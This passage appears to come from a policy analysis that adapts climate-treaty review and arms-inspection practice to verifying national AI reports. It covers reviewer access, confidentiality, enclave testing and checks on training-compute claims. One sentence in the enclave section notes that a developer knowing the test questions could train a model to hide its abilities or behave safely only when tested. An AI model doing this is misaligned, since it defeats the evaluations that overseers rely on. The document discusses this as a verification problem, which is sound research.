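The lead reviewers' conclusions indicate the problems that review teams typically meet. Some countries leave out required tables or describe in words what belongs in a table. Many countries whose targets are conditional, for example on receiving foreign money, do not say exactly what the conditions are. Others base their forecasts on older data than the inventory in the same report. The rules also cause some of the trouble. C2ES, an American climate think tank, reports that governments found certain paragraphs ambiguous or even contradictory, and that the official reporting software arrived late.

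The UNFCCC does not seem to publish how often confidentiality has limited a review. In 2026, the lead reviewers agreed on guidance for eight recurring issues, and confidentiality was not among them. Secrecy may rarely matter in climate reviews, or teams may accept a "C" (confidential) entry without pursuing it further. The secretariat could settle this by publishing yearly totals from its register, which would reveal almost nothing about the secrets.

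*The Quiet Success of the Paris Agreement Enhanced Transparency Framework*, a brief from the University of Maryland's Center for Global Sustainability, calls the first round a solid start. Its main criticism is that governments and campaigners have given the public questioning far less attention than the framework's designers intended. The gentle approach probably helped persuade so many countries to take part, including some with little practice in reporting.

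### What a finished review proves

A finished review shows how far a report follows the guidelines, but not that its figures are true, because the reviewers rely on information from the country and take no measurements of their own.

Suppose a chemical plant makes 50,000 tonnes of HCFC-22 in a year. At the typical 2023 rate, this creates about 1,000 tonnes of HFC-23. The owner reports burning 98% of it, so the inventory shows emissions of 20 tonnes. Reviewers can check that the government used an approved method, chose a reasonable rate and did the sums correctly. If the incinerator was broken for half the year and the owner hid this, the plant would have released about 510 tonnes, but the report could still pass review.

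To spot a wrong figure, reviewers can divide a country's reported emissions by the activity that caused them, such as the tonnes of coal burned, and ask questions if the result is far from the usual range. Under the guidelines, countries should also compare their figure for carbon dioxide from fuel with a second estimate, called the reference approach. This estimate is based on the fuel a country produced, imported and exported, so it does not depend on what each power station or factory says it burned. Trading partners keep their own records of the imports and exports, which makes a large deception harder to sustain. These checks catch honest mistakes much more easily than a false figure from a single factory.

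### Using the Paris rules for AI

AI reviewers would start without most of these aids. All countries base their climate inventories on methods from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and have to explain any method of their own. Countries have no comparable manual for counting training runs or testing a model for dangerous abilities. They would have to write one before a review team could judge whether a report followed it.

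Training compute would be the easiest figure to bring under common rules, because reviewers could estimate it in two ways, as with carbon dioxide. State A, in the example used earlier, declared a run of 2.0 × 10²⁶ operations. An H100 chip performs about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ useful operations an hour, so the run should have taken roughly 140 million chip-hours. If the company's booking records showed 200 million, reviewers would have good reason to ask about the difference. But the company would hold most of the chip records, whereas official statistics on fuel are widely available.

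The confidentiality rules would be a bigger problem. A climate inventory can have a few figures marked "C" for confidential and still be informative, because most of the others are public. But nearly all the evidence in State A's report is secret. If State A alone decided what was confidential and could refuse reviewers access to it, they might be able to confirm only that the state had filled in the form correctly.

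An AI agreement could keep the codes but require any state that used C to let reviewers see the detail under agreed protections. The other codes are worth copying as they are. An entry marked NE would show that nobody had tested a model for some danger, whereas readers might take a blank space to mean that the danger did not exist.

Reviewers would also have to leave some questions to politicians. Under rules like those in paragraph 149, reviewers could say that State A had correctly measured a failure rate of 0.1% in its safeguards, but not that 0.1% was too high. This limit seems sensible, since rival governments are unlikely to admit a team that might criticise their policies. Other states could still read the figure and object to it.

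The Paris Agreement's approach to conditional targets would work badly for AI. Climate reviewers leave each country to decide whether the conditions on its target were met. Under the same rule, a state that pledged to slow its AI research if its main rival did so could excuse itself at any time by deciding that the rival had not slowed down. An AI review would need evidence about both states to judge such a pledge.

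Trustworthy reviewers would also be harder to find for AI reports, because many of the people who understand the most advanced models work for the companies that build them, own shares in them or hope to work there. The Paris definition of a conflict of interest would be too narrow, since it focuses on whether a reviewer helped with the report. The penalty, exclusion from future reviews, may deter a climate specialist from leaking a factory's output, but it would do little to stop someone who could sell a training method to a competitor for millions of dollars.

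### When the review outlasts the model

The Paris timetable is far too slow for checking whether a new AI model is safe to release. Suppose a company in State A released a model in January 2027. If State A reported as late as the climate rules allow, its report would arrive in December 2028, and the review might appear at the end of 2029, almost three years after the release. Reporting on the day of release would shorten the delay, but a 12-month review could still end after the company had replaced the model. OpenAI, for example, released GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra within about seven months of publishing its May 2026 safety framework.

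A late review would still have some value. It would show whether a company's earlier statements had been reliable, and its findings could apply to the company's next model, since companies often reuse their training and testing methods. An old model can also remain dangerous if someone has stolen its weights. But a late review could not prevent harm from an incident like the attack on Hugging Face, which was over within days.

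Simplified reviews would be one way to speed up the process. The secretariat should send a country a draft assessment within six weeks of receiving its inventory. The country then has four weeks to comment, and the secretariat has another four to publish the result, which makes 14 weeks in all. For 2027, the lead reviewers want to limit one of the checks to the latest five years of data and make it easier to see where a country has changed its codes. They also want to try a few AI tools, if there is money.

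A similar check for AI could begin whenever a company released a model. The government would file a short form, and permanent staff would look for missing entries, unusual figures and changes since the last model. They could do this in days if the form were standardised. The check would only compare the government's statements with one another and with the rules, so its main use would be to pick out the models that needed a full review.

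Standing teams are another possibility. Bossi, an ocean ethicist, has proposed a Climate Integrity Panel that would scrutinise governments between the annual climate conferences. An AI agreement could similarly employ permanent reviewers who already had their training and security clearance. It would not need to assemble a new team ten weeks before each review, and the reviewers could follow up a doubtful answer without waiting two years. With such a team, the following timetable seems feasible:

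| Step | Time allowed |
|---|---|
| Team reads the form and sends questions | 1 week |
| State answers and prepares the evidence | 2 weeks |
| Team examines the evidence | 1 week |
| Team writes a draft | 2 weeks |
| State comments | 1 week |
| Team finishes its report | 1 week |

The whole review takes eight weeks and allows slightly more time for examining evidence than the five days of a typical climate review. Most of the time saved comes from shorter periods of waiting and writing. A state could still delay the review by answering late, so the team should be free to finish on time and list the unanswered questions.

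Permanent teams to review 140 countries would be expensive, and the climate reviews are already short of money and experts' time. Permanent teams for AI would cost much less because only a handful of countries train the most capable models, so a few dozen full-time reviewers might be enough.

But permanent reviewers may grow too friendly with the officials and companies they see every year. The ban on using the same team twice in a row helps to prevent this. An AI body could rotate its reviewers between countries, but they would then learn the secrets of several rivals, so one spy or careless employee could do more damage than in a system of temporary teams. The body could reduce this risk by keeping secret material in the country that owns it, as the Code of Practice prefers, and by limiting each reviewer to one part of a report.

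States would need an easy way to change whatever timetable they chose. Governments have until 2028 to review the climate rules they adopted in 2018, and C2ES points out that the current rules will remain in use if governments cannot agree. Ten years is a long time in AI, so states could write the reviewers' powers and the protection of secrets into the AI agreement itself and let the review body revise the deadlines, forms and test methods every year.

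## Giving reviewers access without releasing secrets

Climate reviewers see a country's secrets only if the country agrees. Reviewers of a national AI report would need a stronger right of access, and states would probably grant it only with limits on who gets access, what they see and what they take away. Arms inspectors have worked under such limits for decades. By late 2026, a group of organisations had tried a computing version of these limits on one of Google's models.

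### Who reviews

Rival states have sometimes inspected each other directly. Under a 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory for 13 years and watched every truck that left, while Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, studied 33 arms control treaties and found that two-party treaties used direct inspection 95% of the time. Treaties with more members used an international organisation's inspectors in about 47% of cases, partly because five states that all inspected each other would need 20 separate arrangements, and thirty would need 870.

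Inspectors from a rival country have strong reasons to look carefully, and their own government will believe them. They are also the people a company least wants in its building. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, point out that the missile inspectors could weigh and scan vehicles but could not enter the factories. This worked because missiles have to leave the factory by truck, but most of the evidence about an AI model stays inside the building.

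The usual compromise is to use international staff. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) employs about 100 inspectors to enforce the Chemical Weapons Convention. Under the convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, the OPCW sends member states each inspector's name, nationality and qualifications, and the states reply in writing. When one state accuses another of cheating, the convention keeps nationals of both off the inspection team. In an AI dispute between the United States and China, this rule would exclude most of the people who have built the most capable models.

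States can also abuse a right to refuse inspectors. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report* lists the removal of approved IAEA inspectors among Iran's acts of retaliation. An AI agreement could let each state refuse a few reviewers a year, after which the review body would choose them.

Neutral experts might be easier to accept. Dong (2026), in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, explains that Beijing sees an evaluation system based on American companies' closed models as inseparable from those companies' interests. Dong, who works at Tsinghua University in Beijing, wants scientists from China, the United States, Europe, Singapore and elsewhere to design the checks together. But an expert from a neutral country may still depend on an American or Chinese company for research access or a future job.

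Domestic auditors with security clearance could see more than other reviewers, but foreign governments would have less reason to believe them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes an "auditor of auditors", a non-profit that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation and whose standards the government would approve. For a national report, this supervising body would have to be international. Its staff could choose which records the domestic auditors examined, watch them work and repeat a sample of their checks. This seems the most practical arrangement for military and intelligence sites.

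International staff can sometimes be shown classified material. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rule *Access by representatives of the International Atomic Energy Agency* requires a company to show an IAEA representative classified information relevant to an inspection once the Commission has authorised the disclosure in writing.

### Finding people the companies do not employ

Inspectors at the IAEA and the OPCW earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, while a senior engineer working on the most advanced AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Few private employers compete for nuclear and chemical inspectors, but many would compete for AI reviewers, including the companies under review. The OPCW also makes inspectors leave after seven years, and losing expertise this way would hurt an AI body even more.

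An international body could afford to pay reviewers more, since 40 reviewers at $500,000 each would cost $20 million a year. Reviewers' past and future ties to the companies are a harder problem. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial relationships and to observe a cooling-off period when they move between the industry and auditing, in either direction. They also want standard terms of engagement, so that companies cannot shop around for a lenient auditor.

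A long cooling-off period could deter good candidates, because knowledge of AI dates quickly and two years away from the work would set them back. The review body could pay former reviewers during that time, as long as they did not work for the companies they had reviewed. It should also make reviewers sell any shares in AI companies. If no independent reviewer has the skills to understand a method, the body could hire a company engineer to explain it, without letting the engineer see a competitor's records or judge the report.

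### What reviewers see

More access makes a finding more reliable, but different questions need different kinds of access.

| Access | What reviewers can do with it | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries | Look for gaps and contradictions | Low, but the company chooses what to include |
| Redacted records | Trace a figure to a dated document | The remaining details may reveal the hidden ones |
| Supervised reading on site | Compare complete logs, emails and test results | Reviewers remember what they read |
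| Questions put to the model | Measure what it does | The company sees the test, or reviewers see dangerous answers |
| The model weights | Examine the model's internal workings and alter them to test it | Theft of the whole model |

Checking State A's report, the invented example from earlier, would require several of these methods. Reviewers would read the chip logs under supervision to check the claim about the training run, and put questions to the model to check its score on dangerous tasks. They could do both without taking the weights away.

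Some tests need the model's weights, such as those that measure activity inside the model while it answers. Reviewers could run these on the company's own machines. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) know of no outside tester who has received an unprotected copy of a leading model's weights just to keep the test questions secret.

Not every reviewer has to see everything. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to a few auditors, on site and under a strict confidentiality agreement. They also suggest using an AI system to summarise or analyse records that are too sensitive to share. This would protect the records, but reviewers would have to check that the system had not missed anything, particularly if the company under review had built it.

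Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance. The first matches the best current practice, and they recommend the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They consider the third and fourth not yet feasible, and only the fourth would let auditors rule out serious deception by the company. A review team that starts work next year should therefore state which level it has reached.

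### Managed access to a site

Chemical plants have trade secrets too, and some sites inspectors might want to visit are military. The Chemical Weapons Convention deals with this through managed access, in which inspectors and the state agree on how to answer the inspectors' question while protecting unrelated secrets. The state may remove papers, shroud equipment, log off computers, and limit sample analysis to whether certain listed chemicals are present. It may also ask inspectors to pick a given number of buildings at random instead of visiting all of them or, in exceptional cases, admit only one inspector to a room.

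A state that uses these protections to withhold full access must make every reasonable effort to settle the inspectors' concern in another way, perhaps by lifting part of a shroud or letting them look in from the doorway. It may not use secrecy to hide a breach. Climate reviewers have no right to such an alternative when a country marks a figure confidential.

The same rules control what leaves the site. Inspectors may not keep material that turns out to be irrelevant. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*, their report may contain only facts relevant to compliance, and staff must, if necessary, make the information less sensitive before sharing it with anyone other than the inspected state.

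Most of this would also work well in a data centre. Reviewers could choose racks of chips at random. They could check a company's logs without reading them, by running an agreed program that reports only whether any job passed 10²⁶ operations. A company that refused to open a log because the job was military would have to offer other evidence, such as power records, that the job was too small to matter.

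This timetable would not work for AI inspections. A state can have five days between learning which site inspectors want to see and letting them in. It must record the vehicles that leave during that time, but this would not detect data sent out by cable. A 400-gigabyte model could be sent over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection in less than six minutes, and a technician could delete the logs even faster. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues cuts the wait to 24 hours and lets officials search people and vehicles leaving the site. An AI agreement should also ban the destruction of evidence from the moment the state is notified, and require the site to record its network traffic from then on.

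Managed access also depends on someone requesting a challenge inspection. Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that states have tended not to do so when the suspected violator is backed by a great power. They suggest that unusual computing activity should trigger a challenge automatically, so that no government has to make the accusation.

### Secrets and leaks at the IAEA

The IAEA must take "every precaution to protect commercial and industrial secrets", according to safeguards texts reprinted in IAEA (2026). Staff who learn a secret may share it only with the Director General and colleagues whom the Director General has authorised because their work requires it. Under national rules, an American company that asks for protection of sensitive information due to go to the IAEA must give full reasons, and the NRC weighs the company's competitive position against the country's duty to cooperate.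 This process is stricter than the Paris rules, under which the country alone decides what is confidential.

Confidentiality also makes states more willing to file detailed declarations. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, proposes an AI version of these declarations, in which companies confidentially list every chip, server and network device in a data centre. The IAEA compares a state's declaration with its own inspection results and with outside information such as news reports, and an AI body could check the hardware lists similarly. Krawec thinks the idea would be hard to carry out soon because no body yet exists that could demand the lists.

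The IAEA has not kept all its secrets. NDTV's *Iran Obtaining Confidential Docs Shows Poor Cooperation* reported that the agency told member states in May 2025 it had "conclusive evidence" that Iran had actively collected and analysed its highly confidential documents. The documents included questions that inspectors planned to ask on coming visits, according to the Institute for Science and International Security. The agency's head, Rafael Grossi, said the breach dated back a few years. Iran called the accusation slanderous, and the IAEA's report did not explain how Iran got the documents.

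That report was confidential, but Reuters saw it. Daily Herald's *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to implement its monitoring responsibilities* shows that the Associated Press saw another in 2026, after the agency had circulated it to member states. Anything that goes to dozens of governments is likely to reach a journalist, so an AI review body should leave trade secrets out of any report it circulates. It should also choose some questions and records at the last moment, so that companies cannot learn of them early and prepare.

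### Tests in a sealed computing environment

Testing a model normally requires one side to trust the other. If the tester sends questions over the internet, the company can read them, and they may end up in its training data. One study that Trask and colleagues cite found strong evidence that about half of 31 models had been trained on leaked test data. According to *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), a developer who knew the questions could also train a model to hide its abilities on them, or to behave safely only on the test.

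A sealed environment, or enclave, avoids this. It is a protected part of a computer whose chips encrypt everything in memory, so even the machine's owner cannot read it. Each chip also holds a secret key from its manufacturer and uses it to sign a fingerprint of the software it is running. This signed record, called an attestation, tells outsiders which program will handle their data. (Attestations can also support claims about training.) The test then works as follows:

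1. One party starts the enclave. It can switch the enclave off but has no other special power over it.
2. Both parties check the attestation against the software they agreed to use.
3. The company sends in the model and the tester sends in the questions, both encrypted.
4. Each party reads and approves the other's code. Either may black out secret parts, provided that those parts use only approved functions that cannot send data out.
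5. The enclave runs the test and releases the agreed result.

The first trial of this kind involved few real secrets. In 2024 OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic tested GPT-2, an old and freely available model, on five rows of a biology dataset.

The trial that Trask and colleagues reported in November 2026 tested a commercial model, Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, on safety questions that no model had ever processed. The questions came from AILuminate, a set of tests run by the industry group MLCommons, and covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Staff at AVERI, a non-profit that audits AI, encrypted the questions, decrypted the model's answers and judged them. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a second test on content that would be harmful in Singapore.

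Both tests worked without Google handing over its model or the testers handing over their questions. Trask and colleagues do not give the model's scores, so readers cannot judge from the trial how safe Gemini is. They write that encryption should slow the computation by less than 5% and that most of the delay came from legal agreements and code review. Half of the 30 authors list Google as an affiliation, and many of the others work for the testers or for OpenMined, which supplied the software.

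The trial also fell short of the full design. The testers could not inspect all of Google's code, because rewriting it with open software would have taken too much work. Google owned the model, supplied the cloud computer and ran the service that signed and verified the attestation, so the testers had to trust Google more than they would under the full design. AVERI knew about the unread code and accepted the arrangement, but a rival government probably would not accept it. The trial used a single H100 chip, while the largest models need many chips working together.

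An enclave's security also depends on its chip maker, which could break the protection by working with the cloud company. China would have good reason to worry if the chips and the cloud were both American. Scientists advising the United Nations doubt that current enclaves could withstand every attack by a state, and suggest neutral data centres that the parties build and guard together. Until those exist, enclaves look more useful for keeping test questions from companies than for protecting military secrets from another great power.

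Reviewers must also make sure that the model in the enclave is the one the company uses. *Attestable Audits* (2025) describes a signed record that ties the result to fingerprints of the model, the test program and the questions. A user could later receive proof that an answer came from the same model. The enclave in that design can test only a compressed version of a large model, so reviewers would need evidence that compression had not removed a dangerous ability.

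### Who learns what under the draft treaty

The draft treaty that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025 creates a Coalition Technical Body to run tests and inspections. Article XIII divides up the results of its tests on models, but Article X gives the United States and China much more:

| Reader | What they learn |
|---|---|
| The body's own officials | They run the tests and see the results |
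| Member states in general | Possibly which tests took place and a summary of the results |
| The United States and China | Everything the body receives or produces that bears on compliance |
| The public | Nothing routinely |

The head of the body may release details to states or the public if doing so might be necessary to reduce the chance of human extinction from AI. No state gets access to a model it did not train unless the owner agrees.

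Special treatment of the United States and China weakens these protections considerably. Article X requires inspectors to pass on only what is pertinent, but it also forbids the body to filter what it gives those two governments. An American company that showed its training records to the body would have to assume that the Chinese government could read them. Scher and colleagues think both governments will insist on doing their own analysis, and accept the risk of leaks because they consider a race to superintelligence far worse. States that had agreed only to report on their own pledges would have less reason to accept that risk. They could give every member the same summary and let a state with doubts ask for another check.

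### The objection that access and doubt feed each other

In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year under a proposed ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Inspections could help tell an underground test from an earthquake, but they also gave inspectors a chance to spy. The treaty signed later that year did not ban underground tests. In *Proving the Negative*, an August article for the national-security magazine War on the Rocks, Daley (2026) argues that limits on AI would face a worse version of the same problem.

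To check that a training run stayed below a limit, a monitor might ask about a data centre's chips, connections and network traffic. The answers could also reveal how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power and which sites do military work. Even a series of routine totals might reveal how often a laboratory starts new experiments, especially when combined with satellite pictures and job advertisements. As AI improves, it will extract more from the same stored data. Governments will therefore restrict access, which leaves doubt about compliance. Opponents at home can use that doubt to demand stricter checks, which expose more secrets. Daley concludes that a better monitor can make agreement harder.

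One option is to ask narrower questions and combine several kinds of check. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* proposes that the parties agree on a short list of claims that outsiders can test, while the weights, training data and test questions stay hidden. Intelligence gathering, whistleblowers and audits would back up the technical checks. Amodo builds verification hardware, so it has an interest in the idea, but the logic is sound. A yes-or-no answer about one training run reveals far less than the run's logs. If three independent checks each had a 50% chance of catching a false claim, together they would catch it about 88% of the time.

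If reviewers could keep changing the threshold in a yes-or-no question, ten answers would narrow a secret figure to about a thousandth of its original range. The parties should therefore fix the questions in advance and limit how often reviewers may ask them. The 88% figure holds only if the checks fail for different reasons. Three checks that all rely on the same company's logs may be little more useful than one.

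The reply works better for some claims than for others. Reviewers could check State A's test score with a narrow query, and an enclave could return a single number. Checking the state's claim to have made no other large training run would require broad information about the country's chips, and Daley expects governments to guard that information.

Daley does not think anyone can prevent leaks completely. He wants designers to measure how much each check leaks, including when a rival repeats it or combines the results with other data. He also wants them to let the inspected state see what the monitors collected and kept. Researchers have tried a method for measuring and reducing leaks on six limited tasks, but not against a hostile government. For the most sensitive questions, a panel that has security clearance or the trust of both sides could publish its conclusions with a range of uncertainty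 and keep its methods secret.

Governments would still have to decide how much doubt to accept, as they did when they debated three inspections or seven in the nuclear test ban talks. Joint trials before the negotiations would at least give them the same evidence to discuss. Scientists spent two decades on such trials for the later ban on all nuclear tests, which would be far too long for AI. Lucid Computing, a start-up, has begun a quicker effort by testing verification equipment on racks of H100 servers. A government-funded team tries to defeat the equipment, controls the test plan and publishes the results, including the failures.

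## Checking claims about training runs

The invented State A declared one training run of 2.0 × 10²⁶ operations in entry 1 of its report, and declared in entry 2 that no other run exceeded 10²⁶. Reviewers could check entry 1 by doing some multiplication and examining the company's records closely. To check entry 2, they would need to know what every large group of chips in the country did all year.

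### Counting operations from the chips

A developer can estimate training compute by multiplying the number of chips, the peak speed of each chip, the time they ran and their utilisation (the average share of peak speed they reached). Suppose State A's company ran 65,000 H100 chips for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds. An H100 can perform at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second. At 40% utilisation, the run took 65,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × (7.8 × 10⁶), or about 2.0 × 10²⁶ operations, which matches the declared figure.

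Utilisation is the hardest of these numbers to estimate, because chips spend much of a run waiting for data from memory or for results from other chips. *Estimation*, the methods page of the AI-tracking research group Epoch AI, gives 30% to 50% as typical for large runs. At 30%, State A's run took 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations, and at 50% it took 2.5 × 10²⁶. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Union, puts the usual range at 20% to 60%. Across that range, the same chips could have done a run that barely passed 10²⁶ operations or one three times as large.

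Reviewers also have to ask which number format the company used in training. Chips can process 8-bit numbers about twice as fast as 16-bit ones. In its guidelines on the AI Act, the European Commission (2025) tells developers to count every operation equally, whatever the precision. If State A's company had used 8-bit numbers throughout and still reached 40% of the higher peak speed, its run would have taken 4.0 × 10²⁶ operations. A false or careless answer about the number format could therefore distort the total more than any plausible error in utilisation.

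### Counting operations from the model

The other common estimate assumes six operations per weight per token. For each token, running the model forward takes about two operations per weight, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more. State A's model has 10¹² active weights and its company trained it on 3.3 × 10¹³ tokens, so the estimate is 6 × 10¹² × 3.3 × 10¹³, again about 2.0 × 10²⁶ operations.

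The formula works well for ordinary training on text. Erben and colleagues tested it on Llama 3.1 405B, whose details Meta had published. It gave 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, while a fuller calculation gave 4.06 × 10²⁵, a difference of about 6%. Most of the gap comes from long texts, which need extra computation to relate distant words. Only about 5% of Llama's training used very long texts, so the formula would be less accurate for a model trained mainly on them.

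The calculation also goes wrong if reviewers use the wrong number of weights. Many models have a mixture-of-experts design, in which only some of the weights are used for each token. If State A's model had 10 trillion weights but used only one trillion for each token, counting all of them would make the run look ten times larger than it was. Image models that reuse the same weights across a picture need a different calculation.

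The error is larger when a developer trains on text that a model generated. The European Commission gives the example of a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10. The developer has to count the computing used to generate all 100, unless the generated data is public. If the samples are equally long and come from a model the same size as the one being trained, generating them takes two operations per weight per token, or 20 for each token kept. Training on that token takes another six, so the simple formula would leave out more than three quarters of the total of 26. This kind of error is likely to matter more as developers put more work into reinforcement learning, which involves many attempts at each task.

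The Commission leaves some computing out of the count, including safety tests, failed experiments and the training of a larger model that supplied examples for a smaller one. These exclusions are reasonable, but states would have to agree on them, because two honest governments that excluded different things could report quite different totals for the same work.

### When agreement proves nothing

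The near-perfect agreement between State A's two estimates should reassure reviewers less than it seems to. Developers usually calculate utilisation by multiplying the number of tokens their chips process each second by the operations each token needs, then dividing by the chips' peak speed. If State A's company got its 40% this way, the hardware estimate already includes the number of tokens and weights. Multiplying everything out gives the model estimate again, so the two would match even if the company had invented the number of tokens.

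Reviewers could avoid this by assuming a range for utilisation, or by measuring it while the company repeats a short part of the training run. They could also ask cloud companies for their billing records, as Erben and colleagues suggest. An invoice for 140 million chip-hours would fit State A's claim, and at 60% utilisation those chips could have done no more than about 3.0 × 10²⁶ operations. But the company may also have rented chips from another supplier, which that invoice would not cover.

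Reviewers can also check a claim against electricity use. An H100 draws up to 700 watts. Epoch AI's formula multiplies this by 1.82 to account for the rest of the server and by 1.08 for cooling and other overheads, which gives about 1.4 kilowatts per chip. State A's 65,000 chips would need 91 megawatts, and over 90 days they would use about 197 gigawatt-hours. The power company has its own record of what it supplied, much as Senegal's lenders had their own records of the country's debts.

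The electricity figure is better evidence of how many chips ran, and for how long, than of how much useful work they did, because a chip waiting for data still draws power. The 1.4 kilowatts is close to the most a chip and its share of the building would use, so a reading of 170 gigawatt-hours would not be a concern. A reading of 300 gigawatt-hours would be harder to explain unless the same meter covered other jobs, in which case reviewers would need readings for the individual racks.

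A mismatch of up to 30% does not by itself show that a developer was dishonest. The Commission's guidelines let a developer use any method that it believes is accurate to within 30% of the figure it reports. If a developer honestly reports 2.0 × 10²⁶, the true figure could therefore be anywhere from 1.4 to 2.6 × 10²⁶. The company in an earlier example that reported 2.0 × 10²⁶ when it knew the figure was 2.6 × 10²⁶ would fall just inside this margin. Its report would still be dishonest, but reviewers could not tell that from the size of the error.

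Erben and colleagues note that honest hardware and model estimates can differ by up to a factor of two, and they would treat a gap of more than a factor of ten as evidence of a breach. That threshold seems far too loose for a national report. It might suit a regulator that sees only a few summary figures, but a team that can read the original records should ask for an explanation well before the gap reaches a factor of two. Erben and colleagues admit that comparing a company's figures with each other cannot detect well-prepared fraud.

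### How far outsiders can get

A rival government without access to the company would have to guess most of these inputs. Epoch AI grades its estimates of training compute by how far off they might be. For its best grade, it expects the true value to be within a factor of three of the estimate 90% of the time. The factor is 10 for the middle grade and 31 for the lowest. Even with the best grade, an estimate of 2.0 × 10²⁶ leaves a range of about 0.7 to 6.0 × 10²⁶, which is too wide to show whether a model passed 10²⁶. Epoch AI gives its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-4 the lowest grade because it relies on second-hand reports of the hardware and training time.

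Public estimates of Anthropic's training compute had typically been too high, Kaplan wrote in the December 2026 article. Some of the models that took fewer than 10²⁶ operations advanced the state of the art. In backslashN's forum thread, a user called Vladimir Nesov revised his detailed published estimates within hours. Nesov had first guessed that one generation of Anthropic's Opus models took about 3 × 10²⁶ low-precision operations, or roughly what 50,000 H100s could do. The new guess was 25,000 H100s, with a different number format, lower utilisation and less training data per weight. Nesov changed several assumptions at once to fit a single sentence from the company, and other combinations might have fitted it equally well.

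Some outsiders estimate a model's training compute from its abilities. They plot test scores against compute for models whose compute is known, then read off the compute that matches the new model's score. Erben and colleagues think regulators could use this for spot checks, since it requires no secrets. However, it assumes that the new model's developer was about as efficient as the others, so the estimate is too high for a company with better methods. This may be partly why people overestimated Anthropic's runs, since Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in abilities to better methods. Reviewers should therefore be wary of accusing a state of under-reporting just because its model performs surprisingly well.

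### Reading logs and repeating parts of the run

Inside the company, reviewers could start with the training log, which lists the chips in use, the data they processed and any interruptions. They could check whether it agrees with the billing records, the power readings and the dates on the saved copies of the model. Real logs of large runs show many interruptions. According to Erben and colleagues, a cluster of 100,000 chips has a hardware failure about every 30 minutes. At that rate, State A's 65,000 chips would have had roughly 2,800 failures in 90 days, so reviewers should be suspicious of a log that shows hardly any.

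Erben and colleagues recommend letting companies submit averages, because the logs of individual chips would be unwieldy. That is sensible for the report, but the company should keep the full logs so that reviewers can pick a few days and recalculate the averages.

A stronger check is to repeat part of the training. It could work like this:

1. During the run, the company regularly saves the model along with everything needed to resume training. It files a code that identifies each saved stage, so it cannot alter that stage later.
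2. After the run, reviewers choose some of the intervals between saved stages at random.
3. They load the stage at the start of an interval into a computer that both sides trust, and repeat the training with the recorded data and program.
4. They compare the result with the stage that the company saved at the end of the interval.

If State A's company saved its model every hour, the run would have 2,160 intervals. If the company had falsified a tenth of them, a random sample of 20 would include at least one false interval 88% of the time, but only 18% of the time if it had falsified 1%. Repeating 20 intervals takes 1.3 million chip-hours, so a trusted data centre with 1,000 H100s would need 54 days, almost all of an eight-week review. Shorter intervals would be quicker to repeat, but the company would have to save the model more often, and each copy of a model with a trillion weights takes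 up at least two terabytes.

Reviewers would also have to check the start and end of the run. The first saved version of the model should contain random values, since a model that had already learned something would point to earlier training that the company had not declared. The last saved version should match the model that the company uses. Otherwise, State A could document 2.0 × 10²⁶ operations perfectly and leave out later training that made the model much more capable.

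Nobody has shown that this works against a determined state. Small rounding differences can build up when chips do sums in a different order, so even an honest repeat may not match exactly. Baker and colleagues list several unsolved problems, including how to detect fake programs and data designed to pass the check. Both governments would also have to believe that the trusted computer, which would hold a company's model, data and training program, leaked none of them. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, call this "a tall order".

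A simpler option is to have reviewers present during the run. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to embed evaluators from several outside organisations, with access to systems and data comparable to that of the company's own risk teams. They would monitor figures such as how the company divides its computing between uses. Reviewers who see records as the company makes them are harder to mislead than those who arrive a year later. But the company invites these evaluators, and another government would want a say in choosing them.

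### Signed records and network monitors

The attestations used in sealed test environments could support a claim about training if each chip also regularly signed a fingerprint of the weights in its memory. Reviewers could then check that the signed records form an unbroken chain from the start of the run to the finished model. Chips with some of the necessary security features are already on sale. Baker and colleagues warn that insecure chips may need replacing, and that a state may not trust chips from a rival's supplier.

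Monitoring devices outside the chips could avoid some of this. Chips that train a model together exchange large amounts of data throughout the run, and a device on the cables between them could check whether the traffic fits the declared work. Other sensors could record power use. Reviewers could fit some of these devices to existing data centres, but each side would have to verify that the other had not tampered with them.

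Scher and Thiergart also propose limiting communication between chips. A data centre might join chips in groups of 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. The slow connections could carry the text of conversations with users but not the traffic of a large training run. Reviewers could inspect the cables and equipment without seeing any code. For State A, this inspection would help more with entry 2 than with entry 1, because it could show that whole halls of chips were unsuitable for large-scale training.

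| Method | Readiness when last assessed | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing estimates and records | Usable now | Erben and colleagues (2025) consider it highly feasible |
| Counting chips on site and watching them with cameras | Usable now where the state admits inspectors | Scher and Thiergart (November 2024) |
| Limiting the connections between groups of chips | Probably needs only minor changes to existing technology | Scher and Thiergart (November 2024) |
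| Signed records from chips | Some features on sale, but serious security problems remain | Baker and colleagues (July 2025) |
| Secure processors added to existing chips | Research; one version might take less than two years to design and test | Scher and Thiergart (November 2024) |
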